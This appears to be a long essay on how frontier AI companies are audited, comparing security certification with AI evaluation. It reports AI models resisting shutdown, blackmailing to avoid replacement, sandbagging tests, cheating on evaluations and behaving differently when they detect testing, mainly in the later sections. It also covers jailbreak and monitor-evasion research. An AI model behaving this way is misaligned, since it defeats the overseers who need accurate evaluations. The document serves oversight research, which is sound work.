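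That finding is weaker than it sounds, because after six years or more it would be hard to show who had seen the notes before an exam. CREST was also in an awkward position, because the chair of its British branch was a director of NCC Group. He stayed out of the investigation, but a panel elected by CREST's member firms decided on the response. CREST did hire an outside investigator, who interviewed 22 people in confidence, and it charges every member the same fee so that large firms have no extra financial influence. But an association that depends on its members for fees and leadership will still struggle to convince outsiders that it can punish one of them.

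### When the examined company picks its examiner

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) treats this kind of dependence as a basic fault in security certification. It starts from Willis Ware's 1970 report, which led to the Orange Book. Ware wanted experts to test a system on behalf of the official responsible for running it, who would have good reason to want its flaws found. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. A vendor wants a certificate quickly, so it will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions, and laboratories that ask more will lose work.

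Governments had anticipated this problem. A laboratory only writes the report, and a government body decides whether to issue the certificate. The government can also withdraw a bad laboratory's licence. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case of a government doing so, while strict laboratories complained that they had lost business.

The researchers' main example is the Ingenico i3300, a keypad on which shoppers enter their card's PIN. The rules required such keypads to resist tapping, but the i3300 had a compartment at the back large enough for a tapping device. A criminal needed only to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs. Criminals were already doing this before the researchers published the attack.

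The keypad was advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers asked which laboratory had tested it, but they couldn't find out or get the report. A licensed laboratory had tested it under a scheme run by the British banks' payments association, but the government body that should have reviewed the result wasn't involved. The case is better evidence that supervision matters than that vendor payment does harm, since the vendor paid for the i3300's evaluation but the government body didn't supervise it.

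The people who relied on these certificates had no say in them. When customers disputed a withdrawal, banks asked courts to treat certification as evidence that the system was secure, often while withholding the evaluation report. Without the report, a customer couldn't hire an expert to look for gaps in the evaluation. Murdoch and colleagues wanted such reports to be public and suggested limiting manufacturers' freedom to choose the laboratory. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends standard terms that stop AI companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

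### What the mandates achieved

Even Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons for using commercial laboratories. The NSA's programme had completed an average of about five evaluations a year, and private companies could hire more people when the work increased. The card brands could never have examined every online shop themselves. By April 2019 their council had approved 97 scanning companies, and there were so many because shops had to buy scans.

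The mandates also set a minimum level of security. Despite their faults, the approved companies in Rahaman and colleagues' experiment made the shop fix at least ten flaws before certifying it. Many small shops would probably have fixed no such flaws if their banks hadn't demanded a scan. Most major software vendors sought C2 ratings, and the features C2 required are now common in operating systems. Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway.

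Regular demand also helps with training, because a firm can more easily afford to train juniors when it knows that public bodies will need tests next year. CHECK firms must carry out CHECK tests regularly to stay in the scheme, and they must have a development plan for every tester. The plan may include a mentor for inexperienced testers and, for team leaders, at least two NCSC events a year.

### When accreditation improved testing

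Changing how evaluators were paid would not have been enough, because independence protects against leniency but can't make up for criteria that measure the wrong thing. The NSA's evaluators didn't depend on vendors for money, and vendors found them too strict if anything, but the products they rated apparently did no better under attack. The evaluators spent much of their effort on documents and required features, whereas attackers looked for mistakes in the code.

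Accreditation also produced paperwork rather than assurance when the certificate covered an older version of the product than the buyer used, or only part of it. For example, the hardware of the IBM 4758, a device that guards banks' encryption keys, had reached the highest level of a US standard, but the evaluation left out the IBM software that controlled how staff could use the keys. In 2001 Bond showed that someone could extract the keys by giving that software a series of permitted commands, without touching the tamper-proof casing.

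The prospects are better when the client wants to know about flaws. A department that runs its own system will suffer if a CHECK tester misses a flaw, and the report has no pass mark that would reward it for choosing a lenient tester. A shop, by contrast, mostly needs a certificate to show its bank. Even so, the NCSC has to ask clients not to treat the test as a "tick-box exercise", and a client who buys a test only because a rule requires it may hope for a short report.

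Whoever supervises the testers also needs to see how they behave with ordinary customers. The card council's test sites are a good idea, but a company that knows it is taking an approval test can use stricter settings than it uses for a paying shop. Rahaman and colleagues avoided this by posing as a shop, and spent only $1,198 on scans. The council could easily afford to do the same every year, publish the results and remove the worst companies from its list. Shops could then see which companies scanned thoroughly, and one that certified a shop with an open database would risk losing its business.

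## Who examines frontier AI companies, with what access and under what rules

AI has no counterpart to the NCSC or the card council, which decide who may test and then check the testers. Each frontier AI company chooses most of its own outside examiners and negotiates with them over what they may see and publish. Government institutes also test models, but they mostly need the companies' agreement to do so.

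### The examiners and who pays them

Most of these organisations specialise in a few kinds of danger, so a company that wants broad coverage has to bring in several.

| Examiner | What it examines | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Whether developers could lose control of their AI agents; companies' risk reports; incidents | Donations, including from AISI, and a small contract with the European AI Office |
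| Apollo Research | Whether models deceive, scheme against or sabotage the people in charge of them | Grants at first; it now also offers a monitoring product |
| Transluce | Behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and the tests companies use to look for it | Donations |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Investors and customers |
| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | Models' ability to attack computer systems | Investors and AI companies |
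| SecureBio | Whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster | Mostly charitable grants |
| AISI | Dangerous abilities, safeguards and sabotage | The UK government |
| CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Risks to national security, such as cyberattacks | The US government |
| Commercial firms such as Schellman and Accenture | Companies' controls and records, with some technical testing | Fees from clients |

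No examiner in the table can force a company to hand over a model. AISI is part of a British government department, but Parliament has not given it that power. CAISI belongs to NIST, which writes standards and does not regulate companies.

METR has done the most to avoid taking money from frontier AI companies. It refuses donations even from their employees, though it still uses their models free of charge. Its public funding comes from AISI and the European AI Office, which both have their own reasons to want honest results.

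The commercial examiners have more complicated interests. Irregular, which supplies cybersecurity tests to Anthropic, helped investigate the Claude incidents. It knew the tests well but was partly examining its own work. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now examines models at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

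In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong. They should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also named Accenture, a consultancy, as one of its evaluators. Ten months earlier, the two companies had launched a partnership to help businesses adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture is large enough to survive without that business, but the partnership gives it a more direct interest in Anthropic's success than METR's staff get from sharing a building with Anthropic employees.

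### From questioning a model to reading a company's records

An examiner with an ordinary customer account can ask a model questions and record the answers. This is enough to find a jailbreak but a poor way to learn whether a model would deceive its developer, because the company's filters may block the most revealing prompts and customers often see only a summary of the model's reasoning.

A company can give examiners more access by sharing the model's full written reasoning, a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, and checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. Examiners can compare checkpoints to work out when an unwanted behavior appeared.

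An examiner with the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can also study the activity inside the model, retrain it to bring out hidden behaviour and repeat a test on exactly the same model. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, warns that reproducing a test may require the weights. She also points out that the software around a model can let a weak model outperform a stronger one, so testing the model alone may give a misleading result.

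Even with access to a model's weights, an examiner can learn little about how the company behaves. The examiner needs logs, training records and conversations with staff to find out whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of a model, or why managers continued a risky training run.

Outside testers' access has grown quickly from a low starting point. METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* calls this work informal pilots or research collaborations and says it should not be described as auditing. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025), OpenAI reported that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February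 to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' full reasoning and information about how staff used and monitored AI. Each company still had to approve any non-public information that METR disclosed.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this was not enough. Its main example is the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened well before the stage when outsiders usually received a model. A model can do harm inside a company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Some models also detect that they are being tested, so an examiner needs evidence of how they behave in ordinary work. Apollo wants examiners to have the same access as employees. It stood to gain contracts from this, but the 2026 incidents support its argument about timing.

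### What METR could publish about Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. It compared the six to examiners who work inside large banks. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information in categories fixed in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

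Two METR reports on 5 November showed how these terms work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

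The disagreement over the threshold is good evidence that METR can contradict Anthropic in public. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) connects the report on research speed to new calls for regulation of AI systems that build their successors.

The redactions are still a serious weakness. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it. Redaction may be an unusually bad problem for reports on research speed, because the facts that show how much AI is helping Anthropic are also what a competitor would most like to know. A report on whether a model lies to its users should need fewer redactions.

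### What OpenAI agreed with four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". The first four agreements, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November, give evaluators considerably less access than that.

| Assessor | Subject | Who will read the findings |
|---|---|---|
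| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning; probably also a test of its monitors | The public, after any redactions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | The public, for released models only; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report |
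| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed plan, in which a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. They will check whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence could contradict a claim on any of these points, which makes the work more like an audit than a general search for problems would be.

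OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to delay publication.

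Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the visiting staff. These staff can read the full reasoning of a handful of models and many transcripts from past training and tests. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI granted and which it refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. Transluce does not consider this access comparable to an employee's.

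Its agreement also forbids it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the committee will see those results.

Sydney Von Arx founded Nightingale, the group that exposed the wiki posts by OpenAI's agents. She told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

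The Hugging Face incident supports Von Arx's view. An assessor with access to Slack might have connected the warning signs that separate OpenAI teams saw in May and July. If the assessor could speak only to approved employees, the right people would have had to be on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

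### Four levels of assurance

Anyone told that a company has been audited needs to know how much the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this.

- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice in January. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
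- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the whole organisation.
- **AAL-3** leaves fewer of the company's claims unchecked, but auditors don't yet have the methods or organisation to do it.
- **AAL-4** would allow auditors to rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. It isn't feasible yet either.

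Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. They recommend that every finding state the conditions under which it remains valid and expire when those conditions change. Such a rule might have protected buyers from some of the old Orange Book ratings, which described software that vendors had already replaced.

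METR's access at Anthropic probably meets much of AAL-2, but the November reports covered only one kind of risk, not the whole company. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI looks closer to AAL-1, because OpenAI decides most of what Transluce sees.

Some of the problems the paper described in January have since become smaller. Most assessments then relied on public information, and when companies shared more, it was usually under individual contracts that the public couldn't read. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outsiders work inside the company, and Transluce and Apollo had explained the main terms of their agreements, so readers can now see what an evaluator was not allowed to do. Developers can still influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication, which the paper also warned about.

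Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, organisations that would get more work if companies followed the paper's advice. This is a reason for other people to decide which organisations qualify as auditors, though it doesn't make the levels less useful.

### Standards an examiner could use

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, covers the relationship between an evaluator and a developer, including the evaluator's independence. Transluce will use it to record the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

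AEF-1 requires a public policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of ordinary security flaws and the most serious weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible, clearly undesirable, likely to help attackers cause harm soon, and possible to fix. Most problems with a model's behaviour don't meet all four criteria, so Transluce puts them in a separate category.

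The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says outside assessors may check a member's own tests, apply different methods to the same question, or supply expertise the member lacks. For example, a company might conclude from a quiz about viruses that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. An assessor could repeat the quiz, ask whether it covers the steps where would-be attackers fail, or check whether the conclusion follows from the score. Repeating the quiz would catch a scoring error but not a poor choice of questions.

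The Forum describes its members' current practice and does not set requirements. It acknowledges that few organisations can do this work to a high standard and that technical standards are missing, so results from different assessors are hard to compare. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI has published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. The principles give OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, much as coordinated disclosure does for software vendors.

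Accountants have a more established product, the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls for security and related matters, such as who can read customers' data. The American accountants' institute now offers SOC 2 together with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from a company that insures them. The combined service includes quarterly technical tests. It would help a bank decide whether to buy a customer-service agent, but it was not designed to detect whether an unreleased frontier model is sabotaging research.

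None of these standards contains an agreed way to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough. Cotra thinks people are talking about auditing and verification before the science can support them, since a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark. An auditor can still check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but most people would expect an AI audit to establish much more than that.

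### What the accord and the laws require

The rules differ most in the standard an auditor would apply. Under some, the auditor would check whether a company keeps its own promises, while under others the auditor would judge whether its practices are adequate.

| Rule | Status | Who may examine the company | Against what criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary; six companies signed | Outside auditors or evaluators, with no set qualifications | The company's own safety controls |
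| Illinois law | Passed in July 2026 | Third parties | The company's own promises |
| Massachusetts bill | Still in the state legislature | Organisations with no ties to industry or government | The company's own safety practices, plus separate evaluations of catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Unlikely to pass in this Congress | Independent third parties | For the largest developers, whether their risk practices are good enough |
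| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Independent evaluators with relevant expertise and adequate security | The code's requirements for assessing serious risks |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September, but it contained no dates. Deadlines followed in December. By 31 December, each company has to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it has to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Companies must hire their auditors a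 month before the standards are due, so an auditor may have to accept the job without knowing what it will check.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is competent to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could meet a commitment with a thorough examination and another could meet the same commitment with a superficial one. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls, agrees to assess them within a narrow scope and then reports favourably. Customers might take its report as an endorsement of the whole system.

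Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her firm would benefit if the government required accredited auditors. Her criticism of the accord is still correct, and security buyers have learned that some examiners will approve almost anything. Her remedies deserve more caution, because experience auditing ordinary company controls would help an examiner check records and report findings but wouldn't help much in judging a test for deception. Desai partly agrees, writing that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess everything.

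American states have moved further than Congress toward requiring audits of AI companies. According to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), California's failed 2024 bill started the argument over compulsory audits, and New York dropped an audit requirement from its AI law before the governor signed it. Illinois passed the first law requiring audits. Auditors under that law check whether a company kept its promises, which rewards companies that promise little. The law could still catch a company that announces strict safety practices and then quietly abandons them.

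The Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, in addition to a yearly compliance audit. Examiners would get models before release and could question the company. An examiner could see several models in a year on this schedule, which would help because a six-month-old report may describe a model that nobody uses any more. The bill would also need far more examiners than the Illinois law does. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are preparing a federal bill that would let the government do some of the work while private auditors grow in number.

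The EU has the strongest legal powers. Under its AI Act, the European AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through experts it appoints. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR advises the office on loss of control, so a regulator that doesn't need a company's permission to examine its models can draw on some of the same expertise.

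The code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the act. It generally expects them to use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own staff, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. A company that looks for qualified evaluators early and can't find any may also go ahead without them. This is fair to a company that has honestly tried, but it means a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule.

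### Accrediting auditors and checking their work

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme for auditors, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties. A firm might qualify to test for biological risks but not to examine a company's internal monitoring. This suits the current examiners better than a single licence would, because few of them could cover every risk. The paper also recommends letting examiners form consortia and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies.

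The evaluators could start such a programme without waiting for a law. But if they ran it alone, they would be deciding whether their own organisations were good enough. CREST's trouble with the leaked exam notes shows how awkward it is for an association to discipline a leading member.

The paper therefore also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. It inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can bar them from doing so. The AI version would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would need its own income, because in security, companies that pay for their own examinations have tended to favour lenient examiners. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments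 could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

Such a body could also help with redactions if it had the right to read an auditor's full file. The public still wouldn't see the evidence that METR found most informative at Anthropic, but someone other than METR and Anthropic could check whether it supported METR's conclusions.

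## What red-teaming and alignment evaluation can measure, and where the security model stops fitting

An inspector with an auditor's full file would still have to judge how much its tests prove. This is fairly easy for a penetration test, because the report describes how the tester got in and the client can repeat the steps. An evaluation of an AI model usually produces a rate or a score, and the meaning of that result depends on choices a client might never think to ask about.

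### The case for treating AI red-teaming as security work

Sinha and colleagues want security red teams to learn to attack AI, and AI red teams to adopt security methods, so that nobody has to build a second set of institutions. Their comparison of the two literatures supports this. The AI papers left out the preparation for a test, and none reported analysing or exploiting flaws in the ordinary software around a model, which is a security team's usual work.

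The comparison shows what researchers publish, which may differ from what testers do. Researchers writing about a new jailbreak have little reason to describe how they agreed on a scope, and company red teams seldom publish full reports on particular products. The gap in practice is therefore probably smaller than the published work suggests.

Their examples of what goes wrong are more persuasive. A security team starts with a threat model of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Papers on jailbreaks often leave this out, so they don't address whether the attacker could have found the same information with a web search. Security testers also share well-maintained toolkits such as Metasploit, while most free tools for attacking AI are unmaintained research code. Disclosure is inconsistent too. OpenAI fixed the flaw that made ChatGPT repeat its training data, but Google later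 released models with the same flaw.

Sinha and colleagues answer the objection that many AI flaws have no fix by arguing that security has lived with such flaws before. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general remedy, so the industry blocks the known attacks and adds layers of defence that make new ones harder. When companies moved to cloud services and connected devices, security teams had to learn the new technology but kept their basic methods.

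### Harms without an intruder

Some of their opponents think security's rules would give AI red-teaming the wrong structure while the technology is still changing quickly. Others had already doubted that red-teaming could do everything people asked of it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed earlier exercises and found that they differed in purpose, what they tested and what happened to the results. It warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk came close to "security theater". Three of its five authors also signed the 2025 position paper. The two papers are compatible, since someone can want more disciplined red-teaming and still doubt that it covers everything.

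Political persuasion is a good example of what the security model leaves out. In December 2025, AISI published a study in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The study involved no security breach, and no single conversation would have revealed the effect. To detect it, the researchers needed control groups and measurements of opinion before and after the conversations, which are standard methods in social science but not in penetration testing.

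Sinha and colleagues accept that AI can harm society as well as the organisation that owns the system. They advise red teams to consult psychologists about mental health and virologists about weapons, and to protect testers from disturbing material. Consulting experts works when they can tell from a model's answer whether it is dangerous. It doesn't work for persuasion, because a psychologist can't tell from a transcript how many people would have changed their minds.

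*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports a similar problem at the company level, where frontier developers' new safety practices often don't match established risk-management frameworks and may even undermine them. A company can therefore adopt a familiar security term without getting the protection that the term used to describe.

Some alignment work suits security testers. AISI's Control Red Team, for example, attacks the monitors AI companies use to watch their own models. The target is clear, and an attack either gets past the monitor or doesn't.

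### One break-in and 300 clean trials

A penetration tester needs to succeed only once. If the tester reads the payroll database and the client can repeat the steps, that proves the database was exposed, and no statistics are needed. A successful jailbreak is nearly as conclusive. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI also measured how much work the jailbreaks took. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, so the later model would have stopped many more people even though both could be broken.

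An alignment evaluator can also prove that a behavior is possible by observing it once. But developers and regulators mostly want to know that a model won't deceive or sabotage them, and for that the evaluator has to infer the model's tendencies from a sample of its behavior.

Suppose a model behaves well in 300 independent trials. If it misbehaves with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no bad act is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

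(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If a model does nothing bad in 300 trials, its true rate of bad acts may be zero, but the test can't rule out rates below about 1%. That limit, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials. A popular model may carry out a million tasks a day, so a perfect score is compatible with thousands of bad acts daily.

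| Clean trials | 95% upper bound per trial | Bad acts still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 |

Large samples are expensive. AISI's tool optstop helps by ending tests once their estimates are precise and continuing the uncertain ones, but most evaluators still could not run three million simulations of a day's office work.

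The trials also have to be independent. An evaluator might write 10 scenarios and run each 30 times. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the evaluator has closer to 10 observations than 300, and the upper bound for 10 is 26%. Evaluators are tempted to repeat the scenarios they have because writing another 290 good ones takes far more work.

A clean penetration test is no more informative than a clean evaluation, since a tester who finds nothing in a week can't give any rate. But the client usually wants a list of flaws to fix, and a penetration test provides that. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) treats test results as just one of four kinds of evidence that a model won't subvert its developers, and the calculation above is a good reason to do so.

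Comparisons between models are easier to defend than absolute rates. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulations may exaggerate how often this would happen in ordinary use, but the models were tested under the same conditions.

### What an act in a test is evidence of

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, which has long measured things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper about models that recognise tests, cites the 1955 article in which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea. They argued that no single result can validate such a test, so researchers have to check a set of predictions. For example, a good test of deception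 should give a high score to a model trained to deceive and agree with other tests of deception, and its scores should not change much when someone clarifies a confusing instruction.

A dispute from 2025 shows why the last check matters. Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3, since superseded, blocked the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the resistance disappeared when two researchers at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, told models explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. They concluded that the resistance had come from ambiguity about which instruction took priority. Palisade later found that some models still resisted in other versions of the test,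 even when told not to interfere.

Both groups saw models disable a shutdown script. A security tester would have recorded the behavior and stopped there, but an alignment evaluator has to explain why it happened, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the prompt was unclear, it can be rewritten, but a model that was protecting itself may need retraining.

Ability tests have the same weakness. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that finds the answer file has shown some skill, but not the one the examiner meant to measure. More generally, *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models.

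### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use if it can tell the two apart, whereas a database server works the same way during a penetration test as on any other day. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by how often it rated a real test as more test-like than a real conversation, so random guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that this ability grows with model size. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark dedicated to measuring it.

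It is difficult to hide a test from the AI being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to conceal from the agent where it was running. The agent still named AISI, worked out who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test, but the runs may have differed in other ways too. To isolate the effect of suspicion, OpenAI and Apollo Research edited a model's reasoning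 in 2025 so that it did or did not suspect a test. Suspicion made covert misbehaviour less common. They had also trained o3 against such behaviour, reducing it from 13% of test runs to 0.4%, but the trained model mentioned being tested more often, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

Two papers from 2026 complicate this picture. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that the reasoning models they tested acted much the same whether or not the models mentioned a test. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, so a model may have one without the others. The effect of recognising a test probably varies between models, so an evaluator can't assume last year's result holds for a new model.

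Evaluators also can't rely on a model to flag a suspected test. In AISI's tests for research sabotage, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5, but both could tell tests from real use when asked. AISI found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested, but that result is weaker than it would be for models that couldn't tell the difference.

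Researchers have had some success in suppressing models' recognition of tests. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, only when it recognised that it was being tested. They then adjusted the model's internal activity, and it wrote code as it did for real users even when the prompt contained an obvious sign of a test. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had trained the model to behave this way. An outside evaluator would also need access to the model's internals. In at least one case, an evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. That was probably the right decision, but it left the developer and the public without the evaluator's assessment.

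If the model suspects it is being tested, the 300 trials in the calculation above sample its behavior under that suspicion. Running more trials makes the estimate more precise but provides little evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Developers use some tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, which can give the model an incentive to score low. Meinke and colleagues' 2024 experiments showed that models could respond to this kind of incentive. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet find a document saying that developers would remove its mathematical knowledge if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%.

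That drop was easy to see because the researchers knew how well the model could do. Outside an experiment, nobody has the true score for comparison. In December 2025 AISI published the results of a contest that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones did but couldn't do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well. Methods that examined the models' internals were promising at first but also proved unreliable.

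Training worked better. A single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an evaluator who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would wrongly flag some of them. AISI advised training the model on the task anyway and measuring what it can do afterwards. This gives a more reliable score but doesn't show whether the model was sandbagging. Few outside evaluators also have permission to retrain a company's model.

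Security has no close equivalent to a model that hides its capabilities to protect itself, since servers don't do this. The nearest comparison is testing employees, who may also behave better or worse when they know how the results will be used.

### How prompts, tools and budgets change the result

The same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on how someone sets up the test. In the blackmail experiment, telling the model not to harm people or use personal information as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%. AISI found in April 2026 that how users phrase their messages affects how much a model flatters them. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 attacks, changing only the attacker's instructions, and found that the tester's wording also affects the results.

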